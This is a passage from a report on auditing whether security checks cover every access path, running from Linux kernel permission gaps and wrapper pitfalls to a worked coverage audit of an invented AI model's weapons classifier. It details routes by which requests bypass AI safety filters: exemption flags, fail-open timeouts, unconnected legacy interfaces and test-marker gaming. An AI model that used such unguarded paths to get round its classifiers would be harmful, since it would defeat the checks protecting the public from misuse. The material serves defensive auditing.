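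One of their rules compares different routes to the same operation. Let A(o) be the set of permission checks that apply to an operation o. If o₁ and o₂ are the same operation, reached by different routes through the code during the same kind of request, then:

A(o₁) = A(o₂)

When the two sets differ, someone has to look at the code and decide whether there is a good reason.

The logs from Linux 2.4.16 revealed several faults. The kernel kept an old version of one command so that older programs would still work, but that version made a change without the permission check that the newer one had. For some settings, the kernel checked permission when a program changed them through one command but not through another. It also checked permission on every ordinary file read, but not when a program read a file it had mapped into its memory, so the program could keep reading that file after losing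 permission.

Linux's developers patched all of these except the last, memory mapping. They decided instead that nobody should map a file that needed a check at every read. Forbidding a route can be as effective as guarding it, as long as something enforces the ban.

A log covers only the code that runs during recording, and one standard set of performance tests ran only about 20% of the kernel's code. Edwards and colleagues added other programs, including some they wrote themselves, to reach suspicious areas. They also recorded only one system call in 20, because a log of every call would have grown faster than the disk could store it.

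Examining the code can reveal a fault on a route that nobody has used yet, such as the one that let a file change after its check. Ordinary programs would probably never have triggered that fault during logging. But logging makes it easier to see which permission the kernel checked, and it produces fewer false alarms.

Both methods are also practical to repeat, which matters because a programmer can add an unguarded route at any time. The code analysis took about 40 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. Zhang and colleagues needed only a few small changes to run it on a newer kernel, though they also had to confirm that the 19 harmless functions had stayed harmless.

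### Indirect routes around a wrapper

Other security tools wrap the program and leave the kernel's code largely unchanged. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) describes the mistakes he and his colleagues made while building one such tool, Janus. It sits between a program and the operating system and allows or denies each of the program's sensitive requests.

A program can often reach the same resource directly or indirectly. The direct routes to a file are the commands for opening, renaming or deleting it, and most wrappers guard those well. An indirect route is any other feature with the same effect. For example, a restricted program may get help from one with wider permissions, even though each follows its own rules. Garfinkel advises developers to learn every way a process can affect a resource, alone and together with other processes.

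He groups the remaining mistakes into four kinds. A wrapper may keep its own copy of the operating system's state, and the copy may become wrong. Something may change between the check and the action. Blocking part of a complicated interface may leave open another part that does the same thing. Denying a request can also do damage. Some programs start with wide powers and then ask to give them up. If a wrapper refuses that request, the program may carry on with all its powers.

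Skilled Unix programmers wrote the part of Janus that kept an inaccurate copy of the operating system's state, and several other people read the code, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel recommended querying the operating system directly instead of relying on a copy. He also urged developers to write down the assumptions behind a tool's security, since a later change to the operating system could make them false.

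Wrappers of this kind remain difficult to build. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) still addresses their pitfalls more than twenty years later.

### What evaluators ask for

The Common Criteria, the international standard under which Australian evaluators examined SanDisk's USB stick, require the developer to argue that nobody can bypass the product's security features. Since version 3.1, this requirement has applied from the second of the seven assurance levels upwards. The developer must supply a "security architecture description" explaining how the product starts up securely, protects itself from tampering and prevents bypass.

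A developer who claims that a check can't be bypassed has to explain why for every interface, including those that seem unrelated to security. Evaluators assess this explanation and use it when they look for weaknesses to test.

The requirements against bypass and tampering closely match two of Anderson's demands. His demand for a small mechanism is reflected mostly at the upper certification levels, where developers must also keep the security code well structured and, from the sixth level, as simple as possible. A product certified at a lower level may therefore have a good written argument that its security code resists bypass and tampering, even though the code is too large for anyone to check fully.

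Evaluators also need to test the argument that a guard cannot be bypassed, but they can test only what they can reach. The Australian team, for example, couldn't fully test the login functions where SySS later found the flaw. Edwards and colleagues called certification "ad hoc and laborious" and thought it had generally done little for the security of common operating systems. They wondered whether enough narrow, automated checks could give similar confidence. Such checks would be easier to repeat when the code changes, but they find only the kinds of error someone has thought to look for.

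### Names for the fault

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of security weakness, and two of its entries describe missing coverage. CWE-424, "Improper Protection of Alternate Path", applies when a product doesn't sufficiently protect "all possible paths that a user can take" to something restricted. CWE-638, "Not Using Complete Mediation", applies when a product doesn't check access every time someone uses a resource, and here MITRE warns particularly about people whose permissions change over time.

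The unguarded old command in Linux fits CWE-424, because a newer route to the same operation had a check. The file mapped into memory fits CWE-638 better, because the program had permission at first and the kernel didn't check again. MITRE classes CWE-424 as a type of CWE-638. Anthropic's contractor gap most resembles CWE-424, although MITRE wrote that entry about access to software, not the content of a model's answers.

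The names help people search for similar faults and compare reports. Web developers already have reason to look for CWE-424 because it belongs to "Broken Access Control", the first category in the 2025 Top Ten list of web security risks from the nonprofit OWASP.

For CWE-424, MITRE suggests several layers of protection, but layers don't help if they all miss the same path, as Anthropic's blocking and flagging did. The advice for CWE-638, which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL) republishes in *Not Using Complete Mediation*, is more useful here. It tells designers to identify every code path that might reach a sensitive resource, and to avoid storing access decisions for reuse.

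### Which methods work for AI products

The software that passes requests to a model and returns its answers is ordinary code, so a company can search it much as the IBM researchers searched Linux. The company could label each answer "unchecked" when it leaves the model and "checked" after a classifier has examined it. Any function that sends text to a user would accept only checked answers, and the search would flag every route that lacks a classifier.

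Such a search would probably have produced a warning about Anthropic's testing switch. But someone who knew what the switch was for might have dismissed the warning as harmless, as the IBM researchers did with their 19 functions. Logs would have shown that traffic from 50,000 contractors was using the switch. A company therefore needs to search the code for possible exemptions and check the logs to see who uses them.

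The rule for comparing routes also applies to AI products. If the same request reaches the same model through the chat app and through a contractor platform, the same protections should run unless someone has recorded a reason for the difference. The company can check this by comparing logs, without judging whether either answer was harmful. A rarely used path may need test requests, because otherwise it will hardly appear in the logs.

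A company can make both searches easier by placing its classifiers beside the model's servers, which all of its own hosted paths share, rather than in each app. But it needs a cloud reseller's help to search the reseller's code, and what it learns about its own servers doesn't apply to downloaded weights, where no filter can be tamper-proof.

Anderson's third requirement is the hardest to meet. The code that decides whether a classifier runs can be short enough to read in full, but the classifier is a large set of numbers that contains no readable rule for which questions to block. The main model's refusal training is no easier to inspect. A company might come close to proving that every answer passes through its classifier, but it can only estimate from tests how many dangerous answers the classifier stops.

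Fixed rules for an agent's tool calls come closer to a reference monitor. A rule that blocks payments above $500 is short, and a programmer can test it thoroughly. Garfinkel's warning about indirect routes still applies, because an agent that can run code or call another program might be able to pay without the payment tool. The limit is safer on the bank account, where it applies to every payment, whichever tool or program requests it.

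## Auditing an AI product's safety layer, step by step

A coverage audit checks whether a protection runs on every access path where a company relies on it. The company's own staff can do most of the work, and they can check coverage without writing any dangerous requests. The steps below use the example of an invented company that sells a model called Wren and tells customers that "a weapons classifier protects Wren".

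### The claim and the boundary

Nobody can test that sentence as it stands. It could refer to one version of Wren or all of them, and to a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or one that only records them. The auditor therefore starts by getting the company to agree to a claim that could turn out to be false:

"Throughout November, the weapons classifier scanned every request to Wren and every answer from it, blocked those it flagged as dangerous, and sent a record of each one to our reviewers."

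Reading, blocking and recording can each fail while the other two work, so the auditor needs evidence for all three.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar first step. The developer turns a policy, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement its safeguards must meet, and ideally states which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. An assumption such as "our contractors are trustworthy" is much easier to challenge once someone has written it down.

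Next, the auditor draws the evaluation boundary. For Wren, the boundary includes every version of the model, the software that carries requests and answers, the classifier, the logs, and the servers of a cloud company that resells Wren. The auditor excludes Wren Mini, an older and much weaker model, and records why.

A company could pass almost any audit by limiting it to the company's chat app. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake "portfolio blindness". AI developers usually run many systems, including research models, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the best-known system can be accurate and still mislead people who judge the whole company by it.

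### Listing the access paths

Wren's safety team lists four access paths: the chat app, the developer interface, the cloud reseller and a test tool for staff. The auditor can't rely on this list alone. The team built protections for the paths it knew about, so a path it forgot is probably both unlisted and unprotected.

Other departments' records can reveal forgotten access paths. Network settings show which programs can reach the model's servers. Billing records show who pays to use the model, including customers on old plans. Server logs show where requests came from. Contracts name the resellers, contractors and outside testers who were promised access.

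Each record leaves out at least one access path. Staff don't pay to use Wren, so their test tool never appears in billing. The reseller runs Wren on its own machines, so its customers don't appear in the company's network settings.

In this example, billing shows five paths and the network settings show six, which together make seven different paths. The safety team had missed three of them: a set of models fine-tuned for customers, an old version of the developer interface that a few customers still use, and a platform where contractors rate Wren's answers.

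The list should also include the company's unreleased models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that advanced models may do harm before public release, for instance if someone inside the company misuses them.

### Paths against protections

The auditor then makes a table with a row for each path and a column for each protection. At this stage, the table includes only what people at the company can document.

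| Path | Records that show it | Refusals tested | Classifier blocks | Flags reach reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Billing, network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer interface | Billing, network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud reseller | Billing | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Staff test tool | Network | Yes | Off, with approval | Yes |
| Fine-tuned customer models | Billing, network | No | Unknown | Unknown |
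| Old developer interface | Billing, network | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Contractor platform | Network | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" is the most useful entry because it shows the auditor where to look first. Replacing it with "Yes" is fair for refusal training when the paths lead to the same model, because that training is part of the weights. This doesn't hold for a classifier that runs as separate software, or for the fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning may have weakened their refusals.

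### Off-switches, defaults and exemptions

The auditor makes a second list of every setting that can turn off a protection. For each setting, the auditor records what it turns off, why it exists, who owns it, who can use it and when it expires. Under the rule for a reference monitor, everyone who can use such a setting is part of the safeguard.

Defaults are easier to overlook than exemptions because a default applies when nobody has made a choice, whereas someone has to ask for an exemption and usually remembers doing so.

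The auditor finds three such settings at the invented company:

- An "internal" mark makes requests skip the classifier. The head of testing owns it, and has approval to turn off blocking for staff who test the model.
- If the classifier takes more than two seconds to respond, the request goes through unchecked. Nobody owns this setting.
- New fine-tuned models start in a "watch only" mode, in which the classifier records dangerous requests but doesn't block them. The customer team was supposed to switch on blocking after a week.

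Engineers say a system "fails open" if it lets requests through when a check breaks, and "fails closed" if it refuses them. Failing open can be reasonable for a minor filter, because customers dislike a product that stops working. For a weapons classifier, refusing an innocent request usually does less harm than letting a dangerous one through.

A switch without an owner is a problem even if it causes no harm today, because nobody will remove it when it is no longer needed. The auditor should also look for protections that depend on the same setting, as blocking and flagging did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

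### Comparing the counts

In November, Wren answered 1,000,000 requests and the classifier read 985,000. The difference of 15,000 is only 1.5% of the total and could easily be mistaken for a rounding error, so the auditor breaks it down by path.

| Path | Requests served | Requests classified | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 610,000 | 610,000 | 0 |
| Developer interface | 290,000 | 289,000 | 1,000 |
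| Cloud reseller | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned customer models | 26,000 | 26,000 | 0 |
| Contractor platform | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Staff test tool | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Old developer interface | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 985,000 | 15,000 |

The 1,000 requests on the developer interface went through because the classifier was too slow. The contractors' 8,000 carried the "internal" mark, which the company had approved only for staff. Engineers built the old interface before the classifier existed and never connected the two. The staff tests are also a partial failure, because the company had approved exempting them only from blocking. The mark stopped the classifier from reading them at all, so it couldn't flag any.

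The number of requests served should come from the model's servers, including the reseller's. If it came from the apps' own logs, a path that bypassed those logs would be missing from both totals and the difference would be zero.

The auditor should match individual requests as well as totals. If the classifier had read 15,000 of the chat app's requests twice, both totals would be exactly 1,000,000, even though it had still missed the same 15,000 requests elsewhere. The auditor should count replies separately, because the classifier might read a request but miss the reply.

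Server logs can be incomplete too. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which means checking that a company's computing power was used the way the company says. If Wren's chips did enough work in November for 1.2 million typical requests, the auditor should ask about the other 200,000. The explanation may be innocent, such as unusually long answers. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a company that can't account for its computing power may not understand its own activities, or may be misleading its auditors. They also say that compute accounting is hard to do well, so auditors doing less thorough audits will probably have to trust the company's figures.

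### Sending test markers

The counts show whether the classifier read a request, but not what happened next. To find out, the auditor can use a test marker, a harmless string such as a made-up word that the company sets its classifier to treat as dangerous. Antivirus programs have long done the same with the EICAR test file, a harmless file they detect as a virus so that customers can check that the protection is on.

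The auditor sends a marker down each path, then checks that the company blocked it and that a flag reached the reviewers. Each path needs its own marker, so that nobody mistakes one path's log entry for another's. The auditor should use an ordinary customer's account where possible, because the company may exempt testers' accounts. The auditor should also send a string that isn't a marker down each path and check that it gets a normal answer. If it doesn't, the path may be broken and blocking everything. The check on answers needs its own marker, which the check on requests must ignore.

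These are the results for Wren:

| Path | Marker blocked | Flag reached reviewers | Cause of any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Yes | Yes | |
| Developer interface | Yes | Yes | |
| Cloud reseller | Yes | No | Flags stay in the reseller's own log |
| Fine-tuned customer models | No | Yes | Still in "watch only" mode |
| Staff test tool | No, with approval | No | The "internal" mark also stops flags |
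| Contractor platform | No | No | Requests carry the "internal" mark |
| Old developer interface | No | No | Never connected to the classifier |

The reseller and the fine-tuned models had perfect counts, so only the markers revealed those two faults. The counts did reveal the fault on the developer interface, where a single marker would almost certainly have missed it because the classifier was too slow for only about one request in 290.

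Like the compliance tests for SSDs, a marker checks only a system's response, not how the system produced it. If the company catches markers with a simple word list in front of the classifier, the marker tests will pass even when the classifier is broken. The auditor should therefore confirm that markers take the same route as real requests. The company can also replay a few examples from the test set it already uses for the classifier.

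Staff could also cheat by treating markers differently from other requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments in which the company can't observe or influence the auditor's tests, and compare them to those regulators use to test car emissions. The auditor can't hide a marker completely, because it has to run on the real product, but can choose when to send it and from which account without telling the safety team.

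### Why coverage needs few tests and strength needs many

A switched-off filter lets every marker through, so one marker is enough to detect it. If any marker gets through on a path, the company's claim is false for that path.

A blocked marker is weaker evidence. It shows that the filter was on for that request, and probably for others that took exactly the same route. But suppose a path spreads its requests evenly over 20 servers and one of them has no filter. One marker has only a 1 in 20 chance of reaching that server. With *n* markers, the chance of finding it is:

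1 − 0.95ⁿ

It takes 59 markers to reach 95%. If the auditor can choose the server, 20 markers are enough to check them all.

Strength is harder to measure because even a good classifier misses some requests. Suppose a tester sends 300 independent harmful requests from a vetted test set and the classifier stops all of them. By the statisticians' rule of thumb, the share it really misses could still be as high as 3 in 300. That is the 95% upper bound, the miss rate *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

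(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The classifier may be much better than that, but the test can't show it. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent. A tester who sends 300 rewordings of the same question learns little about how the classifier handles other questions.

A classifier with a 1% miss rate may still let a persistent attacker through. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 tries would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which a fixed test set can't reproduce, so a company still needs people to attack its classifier.

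### Repeating the audit

Brundage and colleagues call another common error "configuration drift". The model stays the same, but someone adds a tool, relaxes a filter, installs a different classifier or changes the route for some users. They warn that such changes can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically once an assumption no longer holds.

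For Wren, the company could send markers down every path each day and after every software release, and compare the counts each week. Daily markers would usually reveal a switched-off filter on a known path within about a day. They can't reveal a path that nobody has listed, so the company should also rebuild its list regularly and whenever it signs a new reseller or contractor. The schedule should include backup servers, which may run for only a few hours a year.

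The company must also fix the gaps the audit found. It could connect the contractor platform to the classifier and close the old interface, which is simpler than guarding it. It could also refuse any request the classifier cannot check in time. Staff can keep their exemption from blocking, but the classifier should still check and flag their requests. In the next comparison, the number of requests served should match the number classified on every path.

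### What official and expert frameworks ask for

Most published frameworks include parts of this procedure. None of those below clearly requires a full list of access paths, though two come close.

The AI Security Institute asks developers to list their safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. It wants third parties to gather or review the evidence. But it asks for a list of safeguards, not access paths, so a company could complete every step for its chat app without anyone mentioning contractors' access. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of what developers do, is also organised by type of safeguard.

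NIST's guidance comes closer. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, asks developers to document how they monitor each "distribution channel", how they know the monitoring works, and what level of access each deployment gives. To write this documentation, a developer would first have to list the channels.

The draft's examples of channels are all ways for outsiders to get the model, such as a cloud company's interface, downloaded weights, or a version that another company has fine-tuned. The main text discusses staff and contractors mostly as insiders who might steal the model's weights or as people with concerns to report. Safeguards on employees' use of a model appear only in an appendix of possible measures, one of which is to make sure that all such use has "the model's other relevant safeguards".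 A company that followed only the main text would probably identify its resellers as channels but might overlook its own test tools.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) One practice is to map and restrict channels for "unmonitored model inference", which means running a model where nobody is watching. Such a map is very close to a list of unguarded paths, but the document covers AI agents that act against their instructions, and its definition of an incident excludes cases where an attacker told the agent what to do. A company that has made this map for its agents could reuse it to look for misuse.

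The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks companies that sign its safety chapter to describe the versions of a model they offer or use, and how the safety measures differ between them. This description is not a list of access paths either, because Wren's contractors and app customers could be using the same version with different protections around it.

Companies' own policies tend to focus on when a company needs stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, and finds that each policy it originally studied used capability thresholds to decide this, such as whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons. A company with such thresholds still has to work out where the protection must run.

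Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including systems that only its staff use, though they don't separately require a list of access paths. They define four levels of audit, which differ greatly in how likely they are to find a forgotten path. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, and the last column is this report's judgement, based on what they say each level can and can't detect.

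| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Would it find a forgotten path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Unlikely, because it covers one system |
| 2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Only if the auditors happen to sample it |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Probably, because auditors can examine anything |
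| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Very likely, even if the company tried to hide it |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought that level 3 was very difficult at best and that level 4 was not yet feasible. So companies could realistically buy only levels 1 and 2, which are the most likely to miss a path like Wren's contractor platform. A company doesn't have to wait for level 3 to compare its own counts. It can do that this month with some staff time, and give the results to whichever auditor it hires.

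### The deadlines for 2026 and 2027

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the White House announced these dates after meeting the companies on 3 December:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
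|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The dates come from an accord the companies signed with the administration. Semafor calls the accord nonbinding, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

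The first deadline is only for hiring an auditor. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have a month before the board committees are due to meet. Even a level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks, so the committees will probably have little outside evidence to review.

The controls may not deal with coverage at all. The White House described them as a way to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is about the model's own behavior. A coverage audit checks whether the protections against human misuse are running. The companies could still include both in their minimum standards, and a rule that they compare requests served with requests checked would be easy to add.

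### What auditors need to see, and who pays them

An outside auditor with only a customer account can send markers through the app and the developer interface. To find the other five paths to Wren, the auditor needs the company's network settings, billing records, contracts and server logs, and has to interview the people who run each system. The auditor also needs to read the settings that control the classifier.

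This access is broad, but much of it is not very sensitive. To compare counts, the auditor needs to know where each request came from and whether the classifier read it, but doesn't need to see what anyone wrote. A coverage audit also doesn't need the model's weights, which auditors may want for a deeper study of what a model can do. For secret material, Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can.

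Auditors might see more if they worked inside the company for a while. According to GovAI's summary, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that this allows deeper study of risks that depend on internal systems. Forgotten access paths are one such risk, and an assessor who has spent a month at the company may hear staff mention an old test tool.

Governments can't always insist on access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British regulation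 that include the lack of such powers, of independent verification of safety claims, and of controls on companies' internal use of AI.

Money creates a different problem. If the company pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to accept a narrow boundary and hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, depend less on any one client, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At level 3 and above, they want the payment to come from someone other than the company under audit. (Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the demand for audits too.)

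An internal audit team knows the systems better than outsiders do and costs less, but its members work for the company whose claims they are checking. It is probably most sensible to use both, with the internal team running markers and counts all year and outsiders choosing some of the tests and checking the records.

### Why the list can never be proved complete

A marker provides evidence only about the path it travels. If the invented company had an eighth path, tests on the other seven would give the same results. So no outside test can prove that a list of paths is complete, however many markers the auditor sends.

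Comparing independent records can at least suggest how much is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Billing revealed five paths to Wren, the network settings revealed six, and four were in both:

estimated number of paths = 5 × 6 ÷ 4 = 7.5

The auditor found seven paths, so the estimate gives little reason to expect many more. But suppose the auditor had found four paths in billing and five in the network settings, with only two in common. The total found would still be seven, but the estimate would be 4 × 5 ÷ 2 = 10, a good reason to keep looking.

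With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. It also assumes that whether a path appears in one record is unrelated to whether it appears in the other. But an experiment that one engineer set up on a spare server may be missing from both. If someone is hiding a path on purpose, the estimate is useless.

People sometimes know things that aren't in the records. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees to report concerns, and rewards for those who do. Even for level 4, they accept that no system of checks gives an absolute guarantee. An honest auditor of Wren would write that four kinds of record revealed seven paths as of a certain date, not that Wren has seven paths.

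### Questions for buyers

A customer who builds a product on someone else's model can't carry out this audit, but can ask the vendor about it:

1. Which access paths do your safety claims cover, and which do they leave out?
2. Which path will our requests take, and did your published tests use that path?
3. If a filter breaks or responds too slowly, do you refuse the request or let it through?
4. Which protections change if we fine-tune the model or connect it to tools?
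5. Who reviews the flags that our users' requests produce?
6. When did you last compare the requests you served with the requests your filters checked, and how large was the difference?
7. Will you tell us before you change or remove a protection on our path?
8. Can you give us a harmless marker that your filter should block?

A vendor may have good reasons not to describe its exemptions or internal paths, and could offer an auditor's summary instead. The last question is the most useful because the buyer can check the answer by sending the marker through the finished product and asking the vendor for the log entry.
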